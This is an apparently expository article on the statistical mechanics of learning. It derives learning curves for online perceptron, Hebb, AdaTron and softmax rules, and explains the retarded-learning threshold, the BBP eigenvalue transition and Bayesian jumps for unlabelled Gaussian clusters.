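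This cancellation depends on the training method. The Hebb rule gives full weight to examples far from the boundary, so clusters can bias the direction it learns. If the cluster axis is at 45° to T and ρ = 1, the average of the label-multiplied examples points 20° away from T, towards B. More data reduces the noise around this direction but not the bias, so an error of about 10% remains even with unlimited examples.

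### Training that sees each example once

All the methods above keep the whole training set. In online learning, the learner adjusts its weights after each example and then discards it, so α counts both examples and steps. Engel and Van den Broeck point out that discarding examples doesn't change the result of the Hebb rule, because each example adds its own term to the sum regardless of the others. One pass therefore loses no accuracy on balanced round clouds with cloud labels, where averaging is optimal.

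For other rules, we need to follow the weight vector w as it changes. Let ℓ be its length, R the cosine of its angle to T, t the projection of the new example onto w/ℓ and y its projection onto T. The update is

w → w + (η/N) τ x F,

where η is the learning rate and F says how strongly the example counts. The Hebb rule has F = 1. The perceptron rule, Frank Rosenblatt's original algorithm, has F = 1 for a misclassified example and F = 0 otherwise.

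Multiplying the update by T shows that w·T changes by (η/N)|y|F. Squaring the update shows that ℓ² changes by (1/N)(2ηℓ τtF + η²F²), since |x|² is close to N. Each step is tiny, and it takes a number of steps proportional to N to change R noticeably. Over so many steps the fluctuations average out. Since w·T = ℓR, the two changes turn into a pair of differential equations:

dℓ/dα = η⟨τtF⟩ + (η²/2ℓ)⟨F²⟩

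dR/dα = (η/ℓ)⟨(|y| − Rτt)F⟩ − (Rη²/2ℓ²)⟨F²⟩.

In the equation for R, the η term represents the rotation of w towards the teacher, and the η² term represents the reduction in R caused by the noise in each example. Each new example is independent of w, so t and y are standard normal variables with correlation R. All the averages therefore depend only on R and, for some rules, ℓ, so the equations are closed. The replica method isn't needed because each example is used only once. Mace and Coolen found essentially perfect agreement between the equations and simulations with 1,000 dimensions.

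For the perceptron rule ⟨F²⟩ is simply the error ε. When ε is small, rotation and noise nearly balance, and this happens when

ε = η/(π√(2π) ℓ).

The component of w perpendicular to the teacher then has a constant length, about 0.40η. The error can fall only because w gets longer, which makes this component relatively smaller. But w gets longer only when the student makes mistakes, and these become rarer. Substituting the balance into the first equation gives dℓ/dα proportional to 1/ℓ², so ℓ grows as α^(1/3) and the error falls as 0.278 α^(−1/3). This is slower than the Hebb rule, even though the Hebb update does not depend on whether the student was right.

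| One-pass rule | Large-α error | α needed for 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, fixed rate | 0.278/α^(1/3) | 21,500 |
| Hebb | 0.399/√α | 1,590 |
| AdaTron, η = 3/2 | 1.33/α | 133 |
| Perceptron, best falling rate | 1.27/α | 127 |
| Best possible rule | 0.883/α | 88 |

A falling learning rate improves the perceptron rule. Mace and Coolen show that η ≈ 2√(2π) ℓ/α removes the noise quickly enough to bring the error down to 4/(πα). *On-line Learning of Dichotomies* also obtains an error proportional to 1/P with an optimised schedule, for a perceptron whose weights are rescaled after each step. The AdaTron rule achieves the same scaling with a fixed rate, because it corrects each mistake in proportion to |w·x|, which shrinks as the mistakes come closer to the boundary.

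The best one-pass rule uses the same function φ(u)/Φ(u) as the best method with stored data. It behaves like the Hebb rule early in training, when u is close to zero for all examples, and like AdaTron with η = 1 late in training. Its constant, 0.883, is exactly twice the Bayes-optimal 0.442. Late in training, storing the examples therefore halves the number needed to reach a given error, a much smaller effect than the difference between a good and a bad one-pass rule.

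Forgetting does much more harm when the weights are ±1. Urbanczik's *On-line learning in a discrete state space* considers a student that can store only one of two values per weight between examples. In the limit of large N, no one-pass algorithm achieves any overlap with a ±1 teacher under this restriction. Hebbian learning succeeds if each weight can take about √N values. The student needs the intermediate values to accumulate evidence over many examples, because the evidence in any single example is too weak to justify flipping a weight.

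### One pass through clustered or biased inputs

Riegler, Biehl and colleagues (1996), in *On-line learning from clustered input examples*, took the clustered task to one-pass training. The derivation above carries over with one addition. A cluster centre at a distance ρ from the origin shifts the student's projections by ±ρ(w·B)/ℓ, so the equations have to follow the overlap w·B as well:

d(w·B)/dα = η⟨τ(B·x)F⟩.

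The three quantities still change smoothly, both because ρ stays fixed as N grows and because a single example changes w·B by an amount of order 1/N.

*Non-deterministic learning dynamics in large neural networks* (Rae, Heimel and Coolen, 2000) studied inputs with a much larger offset. Every component of every input has the same mean a, so the centre of the data lies at a distance a√N from the origin, comparable to the radius of the cloud. A batch learner could subtract this mean before training, but a learner that receives its examples one at a time does not have the mean in advance. The Hebb rule then fails badly, because w soon points along the mean of the inputs and stays there.

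The perceptron rule still works when the inputs have a nonzero mean. It first uses on the order of √N examples to remove any strong alignment with the mean, learning nothing about the teacher. Most of the learning then takes place over the usual order of N examples. The nonzero mean changes the prefactor of the error law but not its exponent.

But the error does not become a smooth function of α, even for infinite N. Each correction moves the projection of w onto the mean vector by about ηa², which does not shrink with N. Since all inputs share this mean, each correction also shifts the student's decision threshold by a finite amount. The learning curves in the earlier sections relied on self-averaging, which fails here because the inputs have a non-zero mean, as real data often do.

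### The one-third law for softmax classifiers

The exponent 1/3 also arises for learning rules other than Rosenblatt's. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, 2026) derives it for a common way of training classifiers. The student has one weight vector for each of K classes and uses the softmax function to turn the K scores into probabilities, each proportional to the exponential of its score. It trains by stochastic gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. A teacher with K perpendicular weight vectors labels each input with the class to which it gives the largest score.

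Once we remove a shift common to all the scores, two numbers describe the student. The first is its unnormalised overlap D with the teacher, which can grow without limit. The second is the variance Δ of the part of its scores unrelated to the teacher.

The labels are certain, while a softmax probability reaches 1 only for infinitely large scores, so D keeps growing. Late in training, the student is already almost sure about most inputs, and these produce almost no gradient. Only inputs within a distance of about 1/D of a boundary between two classes still matter. They make up a fraction of order 1/D of all inputs, and each one increases D by an amount proportional to its distance from the boundary, which is also of order 1/D. Hence

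dD/dα ∝ η/D², so D ∝ (ηα)^(1/3).

The same thin layers produce both the noise in Δ and the force that damps it. The two weaken together as the layers shrink, so Δ settles at a constant value, about 0.19η/b for small learning rates, where b is the number of examples per step. Meanwhile D, the weight component along the teacher, grows as α^(1/3), as with the perceptron rule. The error is proportional to the angle between student and teacher, √Δ/D, so it falls as α^(−1/3).

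The loss is proportional to 1/D and also falls as α^(−1/3), but for a different reason. Without noise in the gradient, Δ and the error would vanish faster than any power of α. The loss would still fall as α^(−1/3), because it depends on how confident the student is as well as whether the student is right.

Lowering the learning rate pulls the two apart. With η proportional to α^(−γ) and γ between 0 and 1, Δ falls along with η, but D grows more slowly. The result is

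error ∝ α^(−(2+γ)/6), loss ∝ α^(−(1−γ)/3).

At a fixed learning rate, halving either the error or the loss takes eight times as many examples. With γ = 1/2, halving the error takes only 5.3 times as many, but halving the loss takes 64 times as many. Someone who watches only the loss could conclude that the schedule is harmful, even though the error is falling faster.

The error exponent approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1. At γ = 1, the noise no longer falls as fast as the rate, and the formula breaks down. If γ exceeds 1, the steps shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, D stops growing, and both error and loss level off above zero. Even the limiting exponent of 1/2 gives a much slower decay than the 1/α that a tuned perceptron rule achieves. The perceptron rule corrects mistakes by an amount that does not depend on the length of w, so a lower rate reduces its noise without making the student's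 progress depend on ever larger scores.

Kühn and colleagues confirmed the exponents and prefactors in simulations with three classes and a few hundred dimensions. Correlated inputs delayed the onset of the one-third law but didn't change the law itself. The law depends more on the labels being noiseless. When the inputs were features that a pretrained network had extracted from images, the error followed the law with labels from a teacher, but levelled off much earlier with the real labels.

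## Unlabelled clouds: the threshold below which nothing is learned

The two clouds are again centred at +ρB and −ρB, but the points now have no labels. The learner is still given everything about their distribution except the direction B. Its error now stays at 50% until α passes a critical value. This flat start is known as retarded learning.

### Why the average of the points is useless

Without labels, B and −B fit any data set equally well, so the overlap is now R = |J·B|.

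The same symmetry makes the averaging rule fail. The contributions +ρB and −ρB mostly cancel, leaving a remainder of about ρ√P instead of the ρP that labelled examples give, while the noise still has length about √(PN). The signal-to-noise ratio is ρ/√N, which does not improve with more examples.

This happens only if the cancellation is complete. If 60% of the points came from one cloud and the learner knew the midpoint between the centres, the data would have a mean of 0.2ρ along B, and the overlap would rise from α = 0 as 0.2ρ√α. *Unsupervised learning of binary vectors* studies a single elongated cloud and finds that even a small non-zero mean along B removes the transition. In practice, the midpoint is usually unknown, so Buhot and Gordon treat finding the mean as a separate and fairly easy first step. The learner subtracts the mean before searching for the clouds.

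What remains is the spread of the points. Their variance along B is

v = ρ² + σ²,

and their variance in every other direction is 1. For round clouds v = 1 + ρ², so B is the direction of largest variance.

### Why a critical number of examples appears

A learner can use the spread by guessing the labels. Suppose it has a direction J with a small overlap R. It weights each point by the projection J·x, as a rough guess at the label, and averages the weighted points. Over P new points this average is

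J + (v − 1)R B + noise,

where the noise has a length of about √(N/P) = 1/√α. The learner subtracts J and takes what is left as its next direction. The signal has length (v − 1)R, so as long as R is small the new overlap is about

(v − 1)√α × R.

Each round multiplies the overlap by the same factor. At ρ = 1 the factor is √α, so with four examples per dimension the overlap doubles in each round, and with a quarter of an example per dimension it halves. A random starting direction has an overlap of about 1/√N, or 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. If the factor is above 1, a few rounds turn this accident into a real alignment, and the sign of the accident decides whether J ends up near B or near −B. If the factor is below 1, the alignment dies out. The two cases meet at

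α_c = 1/(v − 1)².

Labelled learning has no such threshold because the pull of a labelled example does not depend on how good J already is. Without labels, the learner needs some overlap to guess labels well enough to increase that overlap.

This argument assumes the learner gets new points in every round, but a real learner usually reuses one training set. The replica equations cover that case and give the same threshold.

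### The principal-component curve

Principal component analysis chooses the direction J along which the training points have the largest variance. In the replica calculation this is the cost V(γ) = −γ²/2. The inner problem is to minimise −cγ²/2 + (γ − t)²/2, and for c < 1 the solution is γ = t/(1 − c). Each example therefore pulls in proportion to its own projection:

γ(t) − t = kt, with k = c/(1 − c).

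The two replica equations then need only two averages over new examples. The variance of the data along J gives ⟨t²⟩, and the covariance between J and the direction in which J must turn gives ⟨tz⟩:

⟨t²⟩ = 1 + (v − 1)R², ⟨tz⟩ = (v − 1)R√(1 − R²).

Inserting them, the noise and signal equations become

1 − R² = αk²[1 + (v − 1)R²],

R√(1 − R²) = αk(v − 1)R√(1 − R²).

The signal equation has R on both sides, so R = 0 is always a solution. If R lies between 0 and 1 we can cancel the common factor, which leaves k = 1/(α(v − 1)). Putting this into the noise equation and solving for R² gives the principal-component curve:

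R² = (α − α_c)/(α + 1/(v − 1)), with α_c = (v − 1)⁻².

Below α_c the right-hand side is negative, so the only solution is R = 0. Just above α_c the overlap rises steeply, as the square root of α − α_c. At ρ = 1, R is already 0.22 when α is 10% above α_c.

The stability test for replica symmetry is consistent with this picture. Stability requires αk² < 1, and on the rising part of the curve αk² equals α_c/α. On the R = 0 solution it is exactly 1, so that solution is only marginally stable.

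The result depends on the clouds only through the variance v along B, so a single Gaussian cloud with the same variance along B has the same principal-component curve. Reimann, Van den Broeck and Bex studied that simpler case in *A Gaussian scenario for unsupervised learning* (1996), and Buhot and Gordon took the curve from that paper. The curve also holds when v is below 1, if the learner looks for the direction of smallest variance. If v is exactly 1, the threshold is infinite and principal component analysis learns nothing from any number of examples.

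### What the labels were worth

For round clouds v − 1 = ρ², so the threshold is α_c = ρ⁻⁴. The threshold is 1 at ρ = 1 and 16 at ρ = 0.5.

| ρ | α | R, labelled | R, unlabelled | Error, labelled | Error, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 0 | 24.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.816 | 0.577 | 20.7% | 28.2% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.894 | 0.775 | 18.6% | 21.9% |
| 1 | 16 | 0.970 | 0.939 | 16.6% | 17.4% |
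| 0.5 | 16 | 0.894 | 0 | 32.7% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.913 | 0.408 | 32.4% | 41.9% |
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.943 | 0.667 | 31.9% | 36.9% |
| 0.5 | 64 | 0.970 | 0.840 | 31.4% | 33.7% |

The labelled columns show the averaging rule. The unlabelled columns show principal component analysis, scored using whichever naming of the clouds gives fewer errors. At ρ = 0.5 and α = 16, labelled examples achieve 90% of the possible improvement over guessing, while the same points without labels achieve none.

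There is an exact exchange rate between the two kinds of data. Setting the two formulas for R² equal gives

α (unlabelled) = ρ⁻⁴ + (1 + ρ⁻²) × α (labelled).

The first term is the threshold, the number of examples per dimension that the learner needs before it learns anything. After that, each labelled example is as useful as 1 + ρ⁻² unlabelled ones, which is 2 at ρ = 1 and 5 at ρ = 0.5. Both terms shrink quickly as the clouds move apart. At ρ = 5 the threshold is 0.0016, or 16 points in 10,000 dimensions, and beyond it labels reduce the number of examples needed by only about 4%.

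Labels also do not guarantee a better result if the method uses them inefficiently. For α above 1, unpenalised least squares multiplies the R² of the averaging rule by 1 − 1/α. Principal component analysis, which uses no labels, multiplies it by 1 − ρ⁻⁴/α. It therefore matches least squares with all the labels at ρ = 1 and does better for larger ρ, because it relies on the noise being equal in all directions, while least squares has to estimate the noise from the data.

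### The same threshold in the eigenvalues

Principal component analysis finds the eigenvectors of the sample covariance matrix, (1/P) Σ xxᵀ. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the training points along its eigenvector, and J is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The eigenvalues give a second way to understand the threshold, which a learner can check on data because it can compute the eigenvalues but not the overlap.

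Suppose first that there are no clouds and every direction has a true variance of 1. The sample variances still spread widely around 1, as they did for Fisher's rule, and the Marčenko–Pastur law describes how the eigenvalues are distributed. They fill an interval, the bulk, which ends at

(1 + 1/√α)².

At α = 1 the edge is at 4, so a direction with a sample variance close to 4 is no evidence of structure.

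Now add the clouds. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) works out what happens to the largest eigenvalue when one direction has extra variance. Let Z be the sample covariance matrix of pure round noise, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N. Stretching the data along B adds a rank-one term to the problem, and a number λ outside the bulk is an eigenvalue of the new matrix only if

Bᵀ(λ − Z)⁻¹ZB = 1/(v − 1).

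The eigenvectors of Z point in random directions, so B overlaps about equally with all of them, and the left side is close to the average of λᵢ/(λ − λᵢ) over the bulk. This average falls as λ moves away from the bulk, so it is largest at the edge, where it equals √α. The equation therefore has a solution outside the bulk only if 1/(v − 1) is smaller than √α, which is the condition α > α_c again. Solving it gives the position of the eigenvalue:

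λ = v [1 + 1/(α(v − 1))].

This number also appears in the replica calculation, as the average of γ², the squared projection of the training examples. The R = 0 solution gives the edge of the bulk.

This is the BBP transition, named after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché. They discovered it for complex data, and Baik and Silverstein then located the eigenvalue for real data, according to Sakuma and Valeau (2026) in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*. The derivation above is for one stretched Gaussian cloud, but Banks and Moore (2016) state the same formula for Gaussian mixtures in *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization*.

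At ρ = 1, the true variance along B is 2. With α = 4, the bulk ends at 2.25 and the largest eigenvalue is at 2.5. The true variance therefore lies inside the bulk, and the eigenvalue is visible only because noise raises it. *Mathematics of Data Science* shows two simulations with 500 dimensions and 1,000 points, where the threshold for the extra variance v − 1 is 0.71. With an extra variance of 1.5, one eigenvalue is clearly separate from the rest. With 0.5, the histogram of eigenvalues looks just like that of pure noise.

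For a single stretched cloud, Sakuma and Valeau give the eigenvalue's fluctuations as Gaussian, with a size proportional to 1/√P. With N = 1,000, P = 4,000 and v = 2, the standard deviation is about 0.04, much less than the eigenvalue's distance of 0.25 from the edge. Below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge and carries no information about v. For compressing data with principal component analysis, *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) therefore recommends keeping only the components whose eigenvalues lie above the edge of the bulk.

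The transition occurs when P and N grow together. Sakuma and Valeau point out that when N/P goes to zero, the bulk shrinks to a point and every direction with extra variance becomes detectable.

### Looking for something other than variance

Variance is a crude summary of two clouds, so a method that looks for the clouds themselves might start learning from fewer examples. The first papers on the subject examined this possibility.

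In 1993 and 1994, Michael Biehl and Andreas Mietzner compared choosing the direction of largest variance with choosing the direction of largest gap. The largest gap is where the projections of the training points stay as far as possible from the midpoint. Both criteria need a critical number of examples, and their performance beyond that number depends strongly on the shape of the clouds. The gap is unreliable when the clouds overlap. For round clouds with ρ up to 1, the projections onto B have a single peak at the midpoint, so there is no gap even with unlimited data. The gap also depends only on the points nearest the midpoint, whereas every point contributes to the variance.

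In 1994, Watkin and Nadal used Bayesian inference over the unknown direction to study how well the best possible method could do. They found that this method also learns nothing about the direction below a critical number of examples, and that any problem with this kind of symmetry should behave the same way.

Buhot and Gordon's equation 17 shows how much the best method gains for round clouds. Its curve is

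R² = αρ²T/(1 + αρ²T), with T = ⟨tanh²(ρRt)⟩.

This is the labelled curve with α replaced by αT. Since tanh(ρRt) is the expected label of a point with projection t, T measures how well the learner can guess the labels, and it would be 1 if the guesses were perfect. When R is small, T is about ρ²R², and putting this into the formula gives α = ρ⁻⁴. The best method therefore starts learning at the same threshold as principal component analysis.

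Above the threshold, the best method is only slightly better than the principal component. At ρ = 1 and α = 4, it has an overlap of 0.787 and an error of 21.6%, compared with 0.775 and 21.9% for the principal component. For very large α, the best method needs about 1.8 times as many examples as labelled learning, and the principal component needs twice as many as labelled learning. The two methods perform similarly because the best pull is nearly proportional to t as long as ρRt is small. The advantage can be much larger for clouds that are narrow along B, and the overlap may also jump for such clouds.

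Reimann and Van den Broeck (1996), in *Learning by examples from a nonuniform distribution*, put these results into one framework. Their replica calculation covers any distribution with one special direction, whether the examples have random labels, a teacher's labels or no labels. They solved all three cases completely for quadratic objective functions.

### Why no estimator succeeds below the threshold

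The replica method is not a proof, and equation 17 optimises only over costs that are sums of one term per example. Didier Herschkowitz and Manfred Opper removed both limitations in 2001 in *Retarded Learning*, which measures success by prediction. Before each new point arrives, the learner assigns a probability density to its possible positions, and its score is the logarithm of that density at the point that appears. The baseline always predicts one round cloud around the origin. Herschkowitz and Opper ask how far the best learner's total score over the training set can exceed the baseline's.

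Let L be the probability of the data set under the two-cloud model, averaged over all candidate directions, divided by its probability under the single round cloud. The expected lead of the best learner is the average of ln L. This is hard to calculate, but it cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of L, which is easy. For round clouds, a candidate direction that has overlap q with B contributes a factor cosh(ρ²q) for each example, and the share of such candidates on the sphere is proportional to about (1 − q²)^(N/2). The average of L is therefore an integral over q of

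exp{N [½ ln(1 − q²) + α ln cosh(ρ²q)]}.

Candidates with a large q explain the data much better, but there are far fewer of them. To see which effect wins, use the inequalities ln(1 − q²) ≤ −q² and ln cosh(u) ≤ u²/2. They show that the exponent is at most

−(N/2) q² (1 − αρ⁴).

If α is below ρ⁻⁴, this is negative for every q except zero. Candidates unrelated to B then dominate the average, and the learner's total lead over all examples together is at most −½ ln(1 − αρ⁴). At ρ = 1 and α = 0.5 this bound is half a bit. It does not grow with N, so it is the same for 500 points in 1,000 dimensions as for 50,000 points in 100,000 dimensions.

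The bound on prediction also rules out any overlap below the threshold. Suppose some estimator reached a fixed overlap R > 0 at some α below the threshold. The projections of further points onto J would then have variance 1 + ρ²R² instead of 1, and a learner that used this variance could predict each point a little better than the structureless guess. Over a number of further points proportional to N, the total improvement would also be proportional to N, which contradicts the bound.

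Since principal component analysis succeeds above ρ⁻⁴, the threshold for round clouds is exact. Banks and Moore study a nearly identical model, with two clouds of equal size and random centres, and prove the stronger result that below the threshold no statistical test can reliably distinguish the two clouds from pure noise. A clustering program will still divide such data into two groups, but no test can reliably determine from the data whether the groups are real.

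The general version of the argument covers any distribution with zero mean along B and gives the bound (1 − v)⁻². Buhot, Gordon and Nadal corrected this result in a comment, *Rigorous Bounds to Retarded Learning*. For narrow clouds, the exponent can have a second maximum at a large q, so the guarantee may end before (1 − v)⁻². The critical α is still above zero in every case, and round clouds are unaffected, as the inequalities above show.

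The proof also assumes that B is equally likely to point in any direction. A learner that knows more about B may need fewer examples to start learning. If it knows that no component of B is negative, it can look for the direction of largest variance among directions with no negative components. *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks* reports that this halves the threshold, even if B is so sparse that the obvious guess, a vector with equal components, has almost no overlap with it. Knowing everything about the components except their signs can also help when they all have the same size. In *Unsupervised learning of binary vectors*, when the variance along B differs from 1 by 0.85, learning starts with a jump at α = 1.27 instead of at (v − 1)⁻² = 1.38.

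### Information without alignment

Even below the threshold, the examples contain information about the direction B. In *Unsupervised and Supervised Clustering*, Herschkowitz and Nadal calculated the mutual information between the data and B, which measures how much the data reduce the uncertainty about B. This information can grow at most linearly with the number of examples, and up to the threshold it grows at exactly this maximum rate.

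For round clouds at ρ = 1, the rate is about 0.24 bits per example. In 1,000 dimensions, the first 1,000 points supply about 240 bits about B, but the best overlap is still close to zero. The sphere of possible directions is so large that even after the data exclude almost all of it, the remaining directions are scattered all over it. Two of them picked at random are nearly perpendicular, so averaging them gives no useful estimate.

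The learner gains information at the maximum rate as long as earlier examples don't help it predict new ones. Once the learner has some overlap with B, it can partly predict new points, so each one gives it less information.

### When an estimate becomes worth using

Crossing the threshold gives a non-zero overlap, but using the estimate to predict new points can still do harm. Herschkowitz and Opper show this in a simulation with a single Gaussian cloud in N = 100 dimensions, averaged over 50 data sets. The cloud has a variance of 0.5 along B and 1 in every other direction, so the threshold is (0.5 − 1)⁻² = 4. Their simple estimator takes the most probable direction J, which here is the direction of smallest variance, and predicts new points as if J were B.

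Up to α ≈ 4, this estimator predicts every new point worse than the structureless guess, and its total score falls steadily behind. Between 4 and about 7.5, the gap grows more slowly. Above about 7.5, the estimator predicts new points better than the structureless guess, and the gap begins to shrink.

The principal-component curve explains the delay. With v = 0.5, an estimator that uses a direction with overlap R has an expected loss per point 0.25(1 − R²) nats higher than that of a learner that knows B. For the structureless guess, the difference is always 0.097 nats. At R = 0 the estimator's loss is more than twice as large, because it assumes a small variance in a direction where the variance is really 1. The two losses are equal at R = 0.78. The curve is R² = (α − 4)/(α − 2), and it reaches this overlap at α ≈ 7.2, close to what the simulation shows.

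A Bayesian learner avoids the loss because it averages its predictions over all the directions consistent with the data. Below the threshold those directions are so scattered that the averaged prediction is almost a round cloud, so the learner does about as well as the structureless guess. The simple estimator has nearly the same information, but it discards the uncertainty about J, which matters more than the estimate between α = 4 and about 7.5.

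## Unlabelled narrow clouds: sudden jumps in learning

With unlabelled round clouds, almost all the information about B is in the variance of the data, so the best method barely improves on principal component analysis. Clouds that are narrow along B (σ below 1) also give the data two separate peaks in that direction. At ρ = 1.1 and σ = 0.5, the density along B is 5.6 times as high at each cloud centre as at the midpoint between the centres. But the gap between the peaks is blurred in directions slightly off B and disappears in directions far from it, so the peaks help only once the learner's estimate is already close to B.

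### From a single well to a double well

We can see how the best cost function uses the two peaks by working out its pull. For a given label, the projection t of a new point and its component z towards B are jointly Gaussian, as in the labelled task. Averaging over the two possible labels gives

γ(t) − t = [(1 − R²)/(RD)] × [ρ tanh(ρRt/D) − (1 − σ²)Rt], with D = 1 − R²(1 − σ²).

Here D is the variance of each cloud's projections onto J. The tanh term pushes a point outwards, towards the cloud it probably came from. The other term, which is zero for round clouds, pulls the point back, because a narrow cloud has few points far from its centre.

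The slope of the cost is minus the pull, so the cost has a minimum wherever the pull changes from outward to inward. If ρ² is below (1 − σ²)D, the inward term outweighs the outward term everywhere and the cost is a single well around zero. If ρ² is larger, the cost is a double well. D falls from 1 to σ² as R grows, so the shape can change during learning. When the variance along B, v = ρ² + σ², is below 1, the cost starts as a single well that favours directions of small variance. The well later splits in two if ρ exceeds σ√(1 − σ²), which is 0.43 at σ = 0.5.

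When v is above 1, the cost has two wells from the start, but at first they are too far out to matter. At ρ = 1.1, σ = 0.5 and R = 0.1, they are at about ±13, where there are no data, and the cost between them resembles the downward parabola of principal component analysis. At R = 0.9 they are at ±1.6, just outside the bulk of each cloud, and the cost is now lower for directions along which the points form two groups.

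Inserting the pull into Buhot and Gordon's equation 17 gives the learning curve:

α = R² / {(1 − R²) [ρ² + R²(1 − σ²)²/D − ρ²(1 − T)/D²]}, with T = ⟨tanh²(ρRt/D)⟩.

This is the formula for labelled clouds minus an extra term that accounts for the uncertainty in the labels. That term shrinks quickly as J improves. The distance from the midpoint to a centre, measured in widths of the projected clouds, is ρR/√D. At ρ = 1.1 it rises from 0.61 at R = 0.5 to 1.58 at R = 0.9, whereas for round clouds it would rise only from 0.55 to 0.99. A better direction makes the labels easier to guess, which in turn improves the direction, and the curve jumps if this feedback is strong enough.

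### Three learning curves at σ = 0.5

Buhot and Gordon calculated three cases that differ only in the separation of the clouds.

| ρ | Variance along B | Variance threshold α_c | High branch exists from | Bayesian overlap jumps at | Overlap after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.21 | 0.68 | – | no jump | – |
| 1.2 | 1.69 | 2.10 | 2.49 | 2.52 | 0.81 |
| 1.1 | 1.46 | 4.73 | 3.79 | 4.07 | 0.90 |

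At ρ = 1.4, learning starts at the variance threshold and the overlap grows steeply but smoothly. The best method soon does much better than principal component analysis, with an overlap of 0.71 compared with 0.48 at α = 1.14.

At ρ = 1.2, learning again starts at the variance threshold, and the best method at first relies mostly on variance. Near α = 2.5, the overlap jumps from about 0.46 to 0.81, and the error on new points drops from 27% to 9%.

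At ρ = 1.1 the variance is closer to 1, so principal component analysis needs 4.73 examples per dimension to learn anything. The two peaks become usable sooner, at α = 4.07, where the Bayesian overlap jumps from zero to 0.90 and the error falls from 50% to 5.7%. Labels for the same points would raise the overlap only to 0.96.

Buhot and Gordon's phase diagram extends this to all values of ρ and σ. Jumps from zero occur in a region around the line v = 1, where variance gives little or no information. In the neighbouring regions, learning starts continuously and jumps later, and beyond those the curve has no jump. The best cost can still have a double well there, but it performs about as well as a quadratic cost if the wells are too close together or so far apart that few points reach them. For wide clouds (σ above 1) and for narrow clouds with very small separations, the cost has no double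 well and the curve rises smoothly from the variance threshold.

### Metastable states and the position of the jump

In the cases with a jump, equation 17 still has a low and a high branch over a range of α after we discard the middle root. For Bayesian learning, we choose between them by comparing their free energies.

The calculation uses the same ratio L as the proof for round clouds, which compares the two-cloud model with a single round cloud. The replica method gives ln L per dimension as the value, at the right R, of

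ℓ(R) = ½[ln(1 − R²) + R²] + αK(R).

K(R) is the relative entropy between the distribution of projections onto a direction with overlap R and a standard normal distribution. It measures how much log-probability a learner gains per point by knowing that direction. The term in square brackets is negative and accounts for the small share of the sphere that such directions occupy. The free energy is −ℓ. Setting the derivative of ℓ to zero gives equation 17 again, and the two usable branches are local maxima of ℓ.

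A state is called metastable if it sits at a local maximum that is not the highest. A sampler that starts near B can stay there for a very long time, even when almost all of the posterior probability lies elsewhere. At ρ = 1.1, the state with R = 0 has ℓ = 0 at every α. The high branch appears at α = 3.79 with ℓ ≈ −0.025, so in 1,000 dimensions the directions near B hold about e⁻²⁵ of the posterior probability. As α grows, ℓ rises on this branch and reaches zero at α = 4.07. The Bayesian overlap jumps there, because beyond that point the directions near B hold most of the posterior probability.

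### Can an optimised cost beat Bayesian learning?

For every point on the high branch, Buhot and Gordon constructed a cost function whose replica-symmetric minimum lies exactly there. They concluded that, between 3.79 and 4.07, minimising this cost reaches an overlap of at least 0.84, while Bayesian learning still has none. They kept this position in their 1999 paper and took the root with the largest R as the optimal one. In 1,000 dimensions, the disputed range at ρ = 1.1 covers about 280 examples.

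The claim is hard to reconcile with a short argument for Bayesian optimality, which *Unsupervised learning of binary vectors* gives for J·B. The posterior average of J·B is the projection of the posterior mean onto J, so the best J points along the posterior mean. Using the squared overlap instead removes the need for a slight bias to break the tie between B and −B. The posterior average of the squared overlap is JᵀMJ, where M is the posterior average of BBᵀ, and no J can make this larger than the largest eigenvalue of M. The square of that eigenvalue is at most the average squared overlap between two posterior draws. If posterior draws are almost perpendicular to one another, as the replica calculation predicts below 4.07, every method has an expected squared overlap close to zero.

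*Unsupervised learning of binary vectors* points out that going from an average over training sets to the typical training set assumes self-averaging. This argument doesn't need that assumption, because a squared overlap is never negative, so if its average is close to zero, it must be close to zero for nearly every training set. The argument also averages over all directions B, but this doesn't affect the conclusion because the optimised cost treats all directions alike. So the two replica calculations, one for the posterior and one for the optimised cost, cannot both be right.

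The calculation for the cost is more doubtful because the cost is not convex, and Buhot and Gordon could not rule out lower-energy states with broken replica symmetry. If such states exist, the true minimum is probably a direction unrelated to B along which the points happen to fall into two groups.

Herschkowitz and Nadal replied in 1998 with an exact constraint. The average of ln L, the best learner's expected lead, cannot be negative, so the free energy cannot be positive. At ρ = 1.2 this rules out the high branch below α = 2.515. They found that the free energies become equal at α = 2.527, so the constraint left a gap of only 0.012, in which they did not rule out broken replica symmetry. At ρ = 1.1 the competing state has zero free energy, so the constraint rules out the high branch for the posterior over the whole disputed range. It does not directly rule out reaching that branch with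 a different cost function.

The exact bound in *Rigorous Bounds to Retarded Learning* does apply to every method. For clouds of this shape, no method learns anything as long as

½ ln(1 − q²) + α ln F(q) < 0 for every q between 0 and 1,

F(q) = [exp(ρ²q/(1 + aq)) + exp(−ρ²q/(1 − aq))] / (2√(1 − a²q²)), with a = 1 − σ².

At ρ = 1.1 and σ = 0.5, this bound excludes learning only below α ≈ 2.80, which is too low to settle the dispute, but it is decisive for narrower clouds. At σ = 0.1 and ρ² = 0.99, equation 17 has a high branch from α ≈ 1.05, with an overlap of about 0.95, but the bound excludes any overlap below α = 1.32. The Bayesian jump, at α ≈ 1.38, is consistent with the bound. Buhot and Gordon's rule of keeping the largest root therefore fails for these clouds, and there is little reason to trust it at σ = 0.5. The Bayesian values, 2.52 or 2.53 at ρ = 1.2 and 4.07 at ρ = 1.1, are the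 ones to use.

### A direction with components of equal size

Jumps also occur for the single Gaussian cloud in *Unsupervised learning of binary vectors* when the cloud is flat along B and the learner knows the common size of B's components but not their signs. If B could point in any direction, this cloud would give a smooth learning curve.

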